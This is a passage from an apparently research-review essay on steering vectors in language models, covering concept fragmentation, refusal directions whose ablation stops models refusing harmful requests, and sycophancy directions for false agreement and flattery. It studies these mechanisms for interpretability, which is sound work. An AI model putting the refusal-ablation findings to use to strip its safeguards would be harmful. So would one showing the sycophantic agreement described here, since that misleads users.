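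Of the predictors, granularity comes closest to measuring fragmentation, where no single direction works across contexts. It had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering result found for a concept, and of 0.44 with the number of attempts needed to get close to that result. But it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between concepts in the best result. A direction that rotates across contexts is also compatible with a single causal variable, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents character count along a curve.

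*Curveball Steering* (2026) found similar variation by comparing local steering directions in different regions of activation space. The directions for four behavioural concepts, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and power seeking, tended to form clearer clusters than those for four linguistic traits, including humour and rudeness. Steering along curved paths also improved results more for the behavioural concepts.

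Power seeking was among the easiest behaviours for Bas and Novak to steer. If its directions also fall into separate clusters in Llama 3.1 8B under their prompts, that would weaken the argument that easily steered traits have a unified representation.

### Overlap with other concepts

Steering can also be erratic even when a trait has one fixed direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* traces this to superposition, which forces the directions of some concepts to overlap. Making a reply show the target concept then also changes other concepts, such as tone or topic. The total change needed for an input is that input's axis, which differs between inputs even though each concept's direction stays the same.

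Because a steering vector is an average over many examples, it rarely lies exactly along the axis of a new input. The part that points sideways from that axis can favour either the target concept or its competitors. In a simplified two-dimensional case, suppose the target concept points at 80°, one input needs a change at 30°, and another needs a change at 70°. A steering vector at 50° is 20° away from both axes, but its sideways part points towards the target concept for the first input and away from it for the second. If the hypothesis is right, the target concept should therefore appear at a lower steering strength in the first input.

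The experiments covered 100 concepts. When the sideways part of the vector was shrunk, the target concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the replies stayed coherent for longer, as the hypothesis predicts. Inputs with similar axes did not respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). The paper presents this as confirmation that nobody can tell from the axis which sideways directions will help.

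That last piece of evidence seems to me weak support for this particular geometry, because I would expect the same null result if measurements of the strength at which a concept first appears were noisy, or if the concept had several directions. But the hypothesis only has to be possible to weaken the inference that a trait is fragmented because steering it fails, since it describes a concept with one direction that a single vector steers unreliably. The hypothesis is also compatible with Braun's findings, because Braun mainly compared different behaviours, whereas this correlation compares inputs for the same concept.

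*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a related effect for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many candidate features. Features with close neighbours tended to be harder to steer. At one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model, the correlations between crowding and steerability ranged from −0.22 to −0.51, depending on the measure of crowding and the features included. Crowding depends on a feature's surroundings, so two equally unified features could differ in steerability just because one has more neighbours.

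### Concepts that only seemed unsteerable

One way to test whether failed steering means a concept's representation is fragmented is to keep the model and the concepts fixed and change only how the vector is computed. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, did this for 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. To find a vector for fear of marriage, for example, they asked the model to comment on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it", with and without an instruction to impersonate someone who has that fear. They then looked for a direction that distinguished the two sets of activations.

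Every prompt ended with the same few tokens, which introduce the model's reply, and the researchers had to choose at which of these to record the activation. This sounds like a technicality, but it changed the results completely. The table gives the percentage of concepts that they steered successfully with activations from the marker that opens the reply's header, from the marker that closes it, and from a token selected separately at each layer:

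| Class of concept | Opening marker | Closing marker | Selected by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 |
| Love of a particular place | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| All concepts | 61.3 | 49.3 | 78.2 |

With the opening marker, fears were slightly easier to steer than moods. With the closing marker, the success rate was 99.0 per cent for moods and 10.3 per cent for fears. Both sets of results came from the same model, Llama, so the way it represents fears can't by itself explain the low score. Someone who had only the closing-marker results might well have missed this and concluded that Llama represents moods as unified concepts and fears as scattered ones.

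Davarmanesh and colleagues selected the token with the highest attention to the added instruction. They also changed how examples are labelled. Usually, every prompt with the instruction counts equally as a positive example, but telling a model to act as someone who is afraid of snakes will affect its answer about its greatest fear far more than its answer about the colour of the sky. They therefore based each example's label on the selected token's attention to the instruction. With both changes and their choice of layers, they steered about 95 per cent of the 512 concepts, while earlier methods had steered less than half.

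Steering had therefore failed on hundreds of these concepts because of the earlier method. The later success doesn't show that the model represents each concept as a single direction, either. The successful method computes a separate vector for each layer and steers many layers at once, so a concept could have a different direction in each layer and still count as a success.

This is compatible with Braun's thesis, in which the same behaviours stayed hard to steer across seven styles of prompt. If extracting the vector were the whole problem, at least one style should have made some of those behaviours easier to steer. But Braun's standard procedure used layer 13 and the same strength throughout, so a behaviour that needs a different layer would fail with all seven vectors, however well each one captured it.

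There is good evidence that different concepts need different layers. Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single vector often exists and that the main difficulty is finding the layer and strength at which it works. They gave a search algorithm 50 attempts per concept in three models with up to 70 billion parameters. For some concepts, many settings worked about equally well, while for others a small change in layer or strength ruined the result. When they restricted the search to the 15 layers with the highest directional agreement, the average number of attempts needed to reach 95 per cent of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2. The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

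If steering still fails after a search of this kind, that is better evidence of fragmentation than a failure at one layer, particularly if the direction also rotates from question to question. Most published comparisons between behaviours don't meet that standard. Bas and Novak, for example, steered only at layer 15 and acknowledge that trying several layers might improve results for the categories that looked unsteerable.

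## Refusal: many directions with one effect

Refusal is the best-known trait that researchers have claimed a model represents as a single thing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found a direction in each that controlled refusal. Ablating it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers have since found many directions that affect refusal, some of them at right angles to one another.

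### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions that control refusal, instead of averaging activations and subtracting. In Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are directions at right angles and no λ is negative. The cones had up to five dimensions, although in the larger ones more of the sampled directions had only weak effects.

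Wollschläger and colleagues show that two directions at right angles aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. Ablating one direction leaves the coordinate along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers compute with the altered activation, and they found that by the late layers the second direction had weakened too. They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer.

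The search found several directions that came close to this standard and still affected refusal. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, as expected if each contributes something different. But the search optimised all of them towards the same target replies, and it could in principle have found directions that the model never uses. Changes to the prompt alone could weaken one of the independent directions, however, which is some evidence that the model does use it.

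### Eleven kinds of refusal

The cones concern refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four concern requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human. For each kind, Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector between prompts the model refused and benign prompts it answered.

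In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The seven safety directions formed one cluster and the other four formed another. The differences are too large to be sampling noise, since directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of refusal had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Subject matter doesn't fully explain them either, because each kind covered many subjects. When Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the subject but call for a different kind of refusal, the new directions shifted the model's stated reasons as intended in four of six cases.

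The choice of dataset does matter, though. Two of the 11 kinds are general safety refusals, taken from different datasets. The direction from CoCoNot, which also supplied the four non-safety kinds, has cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with them. The direction from WildGuardMix has cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the same four. Some of the distance between kinds of refusal is therefore probably a distance between datasets. (There is also a bias the other way: ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of benign prompts, which pushes their cosines up.)

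Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of matched prompts. For example, a request for a phone number can name a fictional person, whose number the model cannot know, or a real person, whose privacy it should protect. Each refused prompt had a nearly identical version that the model answered. In each of six models, the directions for the two types of refusal had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. With topic and wording held fixed, the two types look considerably more alike than most of Joad's pairs, though not identical.

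### Adding a direction

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model answered 100 prompts it should refuse and 100 benign ones. At the strengths used in their main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of the prompts it should refuse. Ten of the 11 directions made Llama refuse at least 88 per cent and Qwen at least 93 per cent. With the remaining direction, for incomplete requests, Llama refused 65 per cent and Qwen 50 per cent, which is no higher than Qwen's reported rate without steering.

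The directions differed more in how the model refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for humanising requests replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it failed to understand the question, and with the direction for professional advice, it added that it was not a lawyer. In Gemma, the directions for humanising and unsupported requests produced appeals to the model's limitations in all 25 test replies, and several safety directions produced only appeals to safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Qwen, for example, the humanising direction mostly produced safety refusals.

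Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all have the same effect on whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in style. But at these strengths the models also refused almost every benign request. Gemma refused 93 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the direction. When a model refuses nearly everything, a ceiling effect makes all directions look equally effective.

Their appendix has results for weaker steering in Gemma. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, as a range over the directions in each cluster:

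| Strength, as a share of the main setting | Should refuse: 7 safety directions | Should refuse: 4 other directions | Benign: 7 safety directions | Benign: 4 other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93–97 | 89–95 | 21–29 | 20–24 |
| 30% | 95–99 | 91–96 | 56–82 | 38–40 |
| 60% | 99–100 | 94–100 | 96–100 | 47–71 |
| 100% | 100 | 98–100 | 98–100 | 88–97 |

At 30 per cent of the main strength, the two clusters do not overlap in how many benign requests they make Gemma refuse. Joad and colleagues accept that the curves differ at moderate strengths and nearly converge at the high strength used for their main results. They still argue that the curves have a common shape, so the safety directions may need less strength to produce the same effect.

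These data can't settle that. The comparison requires strengths at which each direction produces the same rate of refusal on prompts the model should refuse, but that rate is near its ceiling even at the weakest setting. For example, the humanising direction produces 95 per cent refusal on those prompts at both 10 and 30 per cent of the main strength, while refusals of benign requests rise from 24 to 38 per cent.

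The refusal rate without steering is also unclear. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group, but Gemma refuses only 20 to 29 per cent of the benign prompts even with weak steering towards refusal. They report that Llama refuses 26 per cent of the benign prompts without steering, so Gemma's true baseline is probably well below 50 per cent too. At the strongest of the weaker settings in Llama, the directions gave similar refusal rates on benign prompts, 30 to 34 per cent, but these were only slightly above the unsteered rate.

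### Shared and specialised features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. As *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) sets out, such a network reconstructs an activation h as

ĥ = W_dec f(W_enc h).

The encoder W_enc computes a value for each feature, and f sets most of these values to zero. The decoder W_dec then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, which is meant to make each feature correspond to something recognisable, such as requests for malware.

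The dictionary for Gemma has 16,384 features at each layer. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten features made the model refuse more prompts in both groups, much as the original directions had. Steering with ten random features had a much weaker and less consistent effect.

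The top 1,000 features for each kind overlapped heavily. Joad and colleagues describe a core of features common to all 11 kinds, plus a tail of specialised ones for matters such as harassment or requests to transcribe audio. On this account, each refusal direction combines the core, which makes the model refuse, with some of the tail, which affects the reason it gives.

The size of the core is doubtful. The paper reports that all 11 lists share 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, but it reports only 731 to 787 shared features for some pairs of lists. Both can't be right, because any feature shared by all 11 lists must be shared by every pair. A list of 1,000 features is also very long for a tool designed to keep most features inactive. Many of the shared features may barely distinguish refusals from answers, and the steering experiments used only the top ten.

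### Removing a direction

If one direction controlled refusal, ablating it should affect every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction separately and tested the model on a common pool of prompts that it normally refused. In Gemma, ten of the 11 ablations turned at most 4 per cent of refusals into answers, and the other turned 14 per cent. The range was 14 to 39 per cent in Llama and 1 to 74 per cent in Qwen, so the effect usually transferred poorly to other kinds of refusal. Ablating a direction that they describe as built from a mixture of all the kinds turned 70 to 87 per cent of refusals into answers.

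A shared component can explain why adding directions and removing them give different results. Suppose that each kind of refusal consists of a shared component c and a component of its own, s₁ or s₂, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The two directions are r₁ = c + s₁ and r₂ = c + s₂, and their cosine is 0.5, which is typical of Joad's results. Adding either direction moves the model's activations equally far along c. If c determines whether the model refuses, both additions work equally well.

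Now take an activation from the second kind of refusal, c + s₂, and ablate r₁. The result is

½c − ½s₁ + s₂.

Half of the shared component c survives, which may be enough to cause a refusal. Ablating the average of r₁ and r₂ instead leaves ½s₂ − ½s₁, which contains no c. The same representation can therefore look unified when researchers add directions but fragmented when they remove them.

This explanation also fits another result well. In Gemma, ablating a safety-derived direction left at most 15 per cent of the refusals in each safety category, but 34 to 45 per cent in each of the four non-safety categories. Most non-safety refusals apparently depended on something they shared with safety refusals, but a sizeable minority did not.

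It fits the individual directions less well. In the toy example, ablating r₁ completely removes the first kind of refusal, but in Gemma, ablating the direction for incomplete requests changed none of the refusals in the non-safety cluster.

The mixed direction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 70 to 87 per cent are the best results from several ways of choosing examples. Directions from equal numbers of all 11 kinds averaged only 27 to 46 per cent, depending on the model and the sample size. The best result in Qwen came from a direction computed from WildGuardMix alone, which isn't a mixture of kinds. In Gemma, a direction from that choice of WildGuardMix examples changed 76 per cent of refusals, while the standard direction from the same dataset changed 2 per cent. Mixing probably helps in Gemma, but the choice of examples seems to matter at least as much. If ablating a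 direction changes few refusals, the direction may just be a poor estimate of the one that refusal depends on.

### Where the directions converge

Tracing a steering vector's effects through the network gives better evidence for a shared mechanism. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (*What Drives Representation Steering?*, 2026) made three refusal vectors by different methods, with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 between them. For each vector they identified a circuit, a subset of the network's connections that carries most of its effect. The circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent. A vector also kept most of its effect when only the circuit found for another vector could respond to it, whereas a random circuit twice as large preserved less than a tenth of the effect.

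All three vectors were for refusing harmful requests, so low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't by itself show that they represent different kinds of refusal. The experiment makes it more plausible that Joad's 11 directions share a circuit, but doesn't establish it.

Different refusal directions may converge very late and only in a rather shallow way. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied refusals due to lack of knowledge in Qwen3 1.7B. Three directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, each turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals, but only about a third of those replies were actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening, without changing its activations, produced actual refusals at the same rate. The three directions may therefore share little more than their effect on the first word.

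Son and colleagues infer that, in both safety and knowledge refusals, the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The direction shared by the two types promotes words such as "sorry", and the parts specific to each type diverge sharply only in the last layers. The two types are still not interchangeable. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals.

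The usual direction also may not represent refusal. It comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, which differ in both harm and refusal, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". Joad and colleagues found that the direction separating refused from answered *benign* prompts had a cosine of only about 0.10 with their main refusal direction, although the benign-prompt direction was less stable. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and *HARC* (2026) finds that the two diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a harm direction could still cause refusals, because harm is one of the usual reasons for refusing.

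### Which kind of unity

The cosines between the refusal directions are evidence against a single shared direction, even if adding each one produces the same refusal rate. The addition results are evidence about whether a direction's effect generalizes and whether the directions act through a common variable later in the model. A direction from one kind of refusal can make the model refuse other kinds of requests, as one would expect if all the directions feed such a variable. Cheng's circuits are stronger evidence for this than Joad's refusal rates, because the rates are so close to the maximum.

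If some kinds of refusal survive the removal of a direction, this suggests either that refusal has more than one cause or that other directions can replace the one removed, but it doesn't show which. The evidence fits a model in which several directions lead to refusal through a partly shared route, and no single direction is the trait.

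## Sycophancy: behaviours that can be steered separately

Different refusal directions mostly have the same effect on whether a model refuses, but researchers have found sycophancy directions that change one sycophantic behaviour and barely affect others. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered models to increase either agreement with false claims or flattery without increasing the other. They conclude that agreement and praise rely on separate internal representations, and that "sycophancy" refers to a family of behaviours.

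Neuropsychologists have long used the same kind of argument to infer the parts of the mind from the effects of brain damage, and their debates show where it can fail.

### Single and double dissociations

A single dissociation, where damage impairs one ability and spares another, is weak evidence for separate systems. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains why with the example of a damaged knee. Walking and running both depend on the knee, but running demands more of it, so someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run.

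A double dissociation adds a case with the opposite pattern. Davies's *Double Dissociation* gives an example from memory research. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could still repeat six digits, a test of short-term memory, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but formed new long-term memories normally. According to the dominant theory at the time, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so KF's condition looked impossible. Damage to a different component in each patient would explain both cases.

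A single system can produce a pattern very similar to a double dissociation, so a double dissociation isn't the conclusive proof of separate functions that Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, thought it could be. Suppose two tasks rely on one system. Patient A has mild damage and scores 90 per cent on task 1 and 60 per cent on task 2. Patient B has severe damage and scores 20 and 40 per cent. A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the reverse, but A beats B on both tasks, as one would expect if B has more of the same damage. Davies therefore follows the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in looking for a crossover, in which A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other. Different amounts of damage to a single system can't produce a crossover if more damage never improves performance.

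Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, write the single-system hypothesis as

t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p),

where p is the efficiency of one process and t₁ and t₂ are performance on the two tasks. If both t₁ and t₂ rise with p, a crossover rules out a single process. But if one rises and the other falls, a crossover is just what a single process would produce. More caution, for example, might improve accuracy and reduce speed.

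Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, object that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They propose a stricter test, called reversed association, which requires performance on the two tasks to move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. A single process can't produce this pattern if performance on each task always rises or always falls as the process contributes more.

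Even then, the processes may not be separate modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a neural network that pronounces words via their meanings and has no separable components for different kinds of word. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reports that when Plaut removed connections from the letters to the next layer, the damage mainly impaired abstract words. When he removed connections to the "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on a meaning, it mainly impaired concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but abstract words made less use of the clean-up units because they had fewer features of meaning in this network.

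Chance can also produce double dissociations. Malharin and colleagues took 100 copies of a simpler network and cut random connections within the same set, those between letters and meanings. Most copies became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but some showed the opposite pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly attributes apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network to chance results at the extremes of a bell curve. Bullinaria replies that many such results disappear in larger networks, where no individual unit matters much. He also argues that Plaut's two damage sites contribute differently to abstract and concrete words, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a module.

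Davies replies to these objections that a double dissociation was never meant as a proof. It is evidence for separate components when they explain the results better than the alternatives do. The same standard suits steering. Experimenters can test many interventions on one network, but they can also find a selective intervention just by trying enough layers.

### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

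Vennemeyer and colleagues define the behaviours by the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y*:

- Sycophantic agreement: y = c, but c ≠ y*.
- Genuine agreement: y = c = y*.
- Sycophantic praise: the reply contains exaggerated praise of the user, whatever the answer.

They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual statements, and kept only questions the model could reliably answer. It had to answer correctly in at least 80 per cent of 50 samples without a user's suggestion, and give the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one. They introduced the user as, for example, a mathematics professor at Caltech, so that calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be excessive. They used neutral remarks such as "That's a passable question" as controls, so that the praise direction would not detect just any comment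 about the user.

Each behaviour's direction was the main one shared by its difference-in-means vectors from all nine datasets. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

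Classification errors changed as the geometry did. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions distinguished agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but identified only 58 per cent of the sycophantic agreements. In the late layers, they identified 93 per cent.

### Target effects and side effects

To find out whether the model uses these directions separately, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along each one and measured all three behaviours. Their selectivity ratio for a layer is

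selectivity = change in the target behaviour / max(1 point, largest change in another behaviour),

with changes in percentage points. The minimum of one point stops a tiny side effect from producing a huge ratio. They call a layer selective if the target changes by at least 3 points and the ratio is at least 3. The table gives average effects across layers:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in target (points) | Largest side effect (points) | Selective layers |
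|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
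| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

Praise in Llama has the largest target effect and the largest side effect. Its side effect of 7.89 points is larger than the target effect in four of the nine rows. Its average target effect is about 5 times its average side effect, compared with 16 times for sycophantic agreement in Qwen3 30B. A selective direction can therefore still have substantial side effects if it is strong enough.

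In Qwen3 30B, steering towards praise produces more praise and less sycophantic agreement than steering towards sycophantic agreement does. A single variable that increases both behaviours can't explain this result.

The praise measure is rather artificial, however. Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete a sentence that began "you are", and a classifier rated the adjective as negative, neutral or positive. This measures whether the model produces flattering adjectives when given a sentence to complete, which may differ from whether it flatters people while answering their questions.

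### The ceiling on genuine agreement

Genuine and sycophantic agreement are harder to separate. The model knew the answers, so before steering it agreed with all of the users' true claims and almost none of the false ones. Half of the claims were true, which put genuine agreement at its maximum of about 50 per cent of prompts and sycophantic agreement near zero. In this experiment, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards.

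Suppose the model has a single dial for agreement, and that it already accepts every true claim and rejects every false one. Turning the dial up can then only make it accept false claims, and turning it down can only make it reject true ones. A single dial would therefore produce the same apparent selectivity.

This is the same problem as with patients A and B. Going by the average effects for Qwen3 30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement gives roughly 17 per cent sycophantic and 50 per cent genuine agreement, while steering away from genuine agreement gives roughly 0 and 41 per cent respectively. Both rates are higher in the first case, so there is no crossover. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that steering stayed selective after they removed the directions for the other behaviours, but that test has the same limitation.

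A better answer comes from one of their harder benchmarks, a set of 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, which covers questions that people often get wrong. In one, the user asks what is under Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. Neither kind of agreement was at its limit here, and Vennemeyer and colleagues steered both directions up and down. The table gives the percentage of all replies that showed each behaviour:

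| Steering in Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 6.2 |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7 | 6.3 |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7 | 9.1 |
| Away from genuine agreement | 49.6 | 5.3 |

Steering towards sycophantic agreement produces more sycophantic agreement and less genuine agreement than steering towards genuine agreement does, which is a crossover. The results also meet Dunn and Kirsner's stricter test, because steering towards genuine agreement raises the rates of both kinds of agreement above their unsteered values.

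The crossover depends on small differences of 2.0 and 2.8 points, or about 49 and 69 replies, at one layer of one model. To produce them, Vennemeyer and colleagues needed eight times the steering strength of their main experiment. They also didn't check whether the model knew the answers, so some of the "sycophantic" agreement may be ignorance. The reported selectivities of 4.5 and 2.9 are the sizes of the target effects, because both side effects were below the one-point minimum. Still, these small effects are better evidence against a single agreement dial than the much larger ones in the controlled experiment.

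Results were mixed on SYCON-Bench, a benchmark of longer conversations that measures how many turns pass before a model stops challenging a user's false assumption, and how often the model changes its position. Steering with the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of position changes by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tests praise directly.

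### Agreement and truth

Even if one variable for agreement can't explain the results, two variables might, with one representing whether an answer agrees with the user and the other whether it is true. Genuine and sycophantic agreement differ by definition in whether the claim is true, so a model could distinguish them without a separate variable for sycophantic agreement.

A small calculation shows that this would reproduce the reported geometry. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, (a, τt). Let a be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. The weight τ is how strongly the layer represents truth compared with agreement. If all four combinations are equally common, comparing each kind of agreement with everything else gives the vectors

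sycophantic agreement: (4/3)(1, −τ)

genuine agreement: (4/3)(1, τ).

Their cosine is (1 − τ²)/(1 + τ²). It is 0.99 when τ = 0.07, as in the early layers, and 0.07 when τ = 0.93, as at layer 25. The directions could therefore separate simply because the model represents truth more strongly in later layers. If that representation then weakened relative to agreement, the directions would move closer again.

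The same two variables, agreement and truth, can also explain selective steering. Adding the sycophantic vector pushes the model towards both agreement and falsehood. Both pushes favour accepting a false claim from the user, but they oppose each other when the claim is true and may cancel out. The genuine-agreement vector has the opposite pattern. The crossover on TruthfulQA is therefore evidence for at least two variables, but these could be agreement and truth just as well as two kinds of agreement, because either pair can serve as axes for the same plane.

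Several details make the truth explanation more plausible. The eight factual datasets come from work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on how models represent true and false statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the completed answer, and in Llama 3.3 70B, recording them two tokens earlier reduced the average AUROC from 0.98 to 0.62. A signal that is strong only at the end could reflect the truth of the finished answer rather than a tendency that produced it. And because the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims, the researchers must have supplied most of the sycophantic answers.

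Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. They partly answer this by arguing that a model that merely echoed its users would not need to distinguish the two kinds of agreement internally. That is evidence against pure echoing, but a model with variables for agreement and truth would also distinguish them. One could test the truth explanation by finding a truth direction using statements that no user has endorsed, removing it, and checking whether the two kinds of agreement are still separable.

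The objection doesn't apply to praise, because Vennemeyer and colleagues varied it independently of whether the user's claim was true. Their title claim, that sycophancy is not one thing, is therefore better supported than the claim that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate mechanisms.

### Why one sycophancy vector still works

The result by Nora Belrose mentioned earlier, known as worst-case optimality, helps explain why a single vector can steer "sycophancy" as a whole.

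The reasoning starts with any linear classifier, w·h + b, that distinguishes sycophantic examples from the rest better than a constant guess would. Under the usual training losses, its average score must be higher on the sycophantic examples. Because the classifier is linear, the gap between its two average scores is

w·(average h on sycophantic examples) − w·(average h on the rest) = w·v,

where v is the difference-in-means vector. So w·v is positive, and adding αv to an activation raises the classifier's score by α(w·v). This is true of every such classifier, so v pushes the right way whichever of these linear encodings the model actually uses. A vector that pointed in any other direction would push at least one of them the wrong way.

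If the examples labelled sycophantic contain more false agreement and more praise than the others, v will typically overlap with a direction for each, and steering can increase both. In the earlier toy model, for example, an averaged vector moved each of two independent features by 0.71 of a step. But the result guarantees only the sign of the change in the classifier's score. The change could be tiny, or later layers might not use the encoding. If the sycophantic examples happened to contain less praise than the others, the vector could even reduce praise.

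A coarse vector should therefore often succeed whether or not sycophancy is unified, so its success is very weak evidence of unity. In practice, an intervention that reduces a combined sycophancy score might mainly reduce praise and leave the model almost as likely to endorse false claims, or it might make the model reject true ones.

### Sycophancy with different motives

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by apparent motive instead of by behaviour. They presented Gemma 2 9B with 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager who wants approval for misleading quarterly results. In each situation, the model played four personas: someone who wants harmony, someone who seeks approval, someone who fears conflict, and a balanced and honest person. They then subtracted the honest persona's activation from those of the three sycophantic personas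 to isolate what each had changed.

From layer 14, linear probes identified the personas perfectly. But a judge model that read the replies and chose among five options, including an explicitly anti-sycophantic persona, was right only 57.8 per cent of the time. For the conflict-avoiding persona, its accuracy was 18.7 per cent, about the same as guessing.

Each persona had a different written prompt, so the separation may have been perfect only because the activations carried information about the wording. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the personas and used situations that suggested each motive. Probes trained on these activations were still 96.7 per cent accurate at layer 18. But the situations also differed from one another, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected regularities in their text rather than anything like a motive.

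The separate representations mostly shared circuits. Jain and colleagues ablated 96 attention heads across six layers. For 26 heads, ablation disrupted harmony seeking more than approval seeking or conflict avoidance, but no head was selective for either of the other two modes. The abstract mentions "distinct attention circuitry", but the detailed results show a largely shared set of heads. Even the most important harmony-seeking heads together accounted for less than 5 per cent of their layer's causal effect.

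Approval seeking is the clearest example of the mismatch. Adding its eight main directions to a run with the honest persona reproduced 98 per cent of the change in behaviour, compared with 86 per cent for harmony seeking and 40 per cent for conflict avoidance. By this measure, approval seeking is the easiest mode to induce, yet it has no attention heads of its own. Removing its main directions from a run that already showed approval seeking had less than 1 per cent of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, after correcting for removing random directions. This removal covered only the last token at one layer, so later layers could probably recover the information from the persona prompt.

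The three modes also share a dominant direction and differ mainly in weaker ones, much as the refusal directions seem to combine a common component with specialised parts. Jain and colleagues have not yet tested whether steering can turn one mode into another. The modes can be read separately, but these experiments have not shown that they can be steered separately, as agreement and praise can.

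## Honesty: what a probe's accuracy and transfer show

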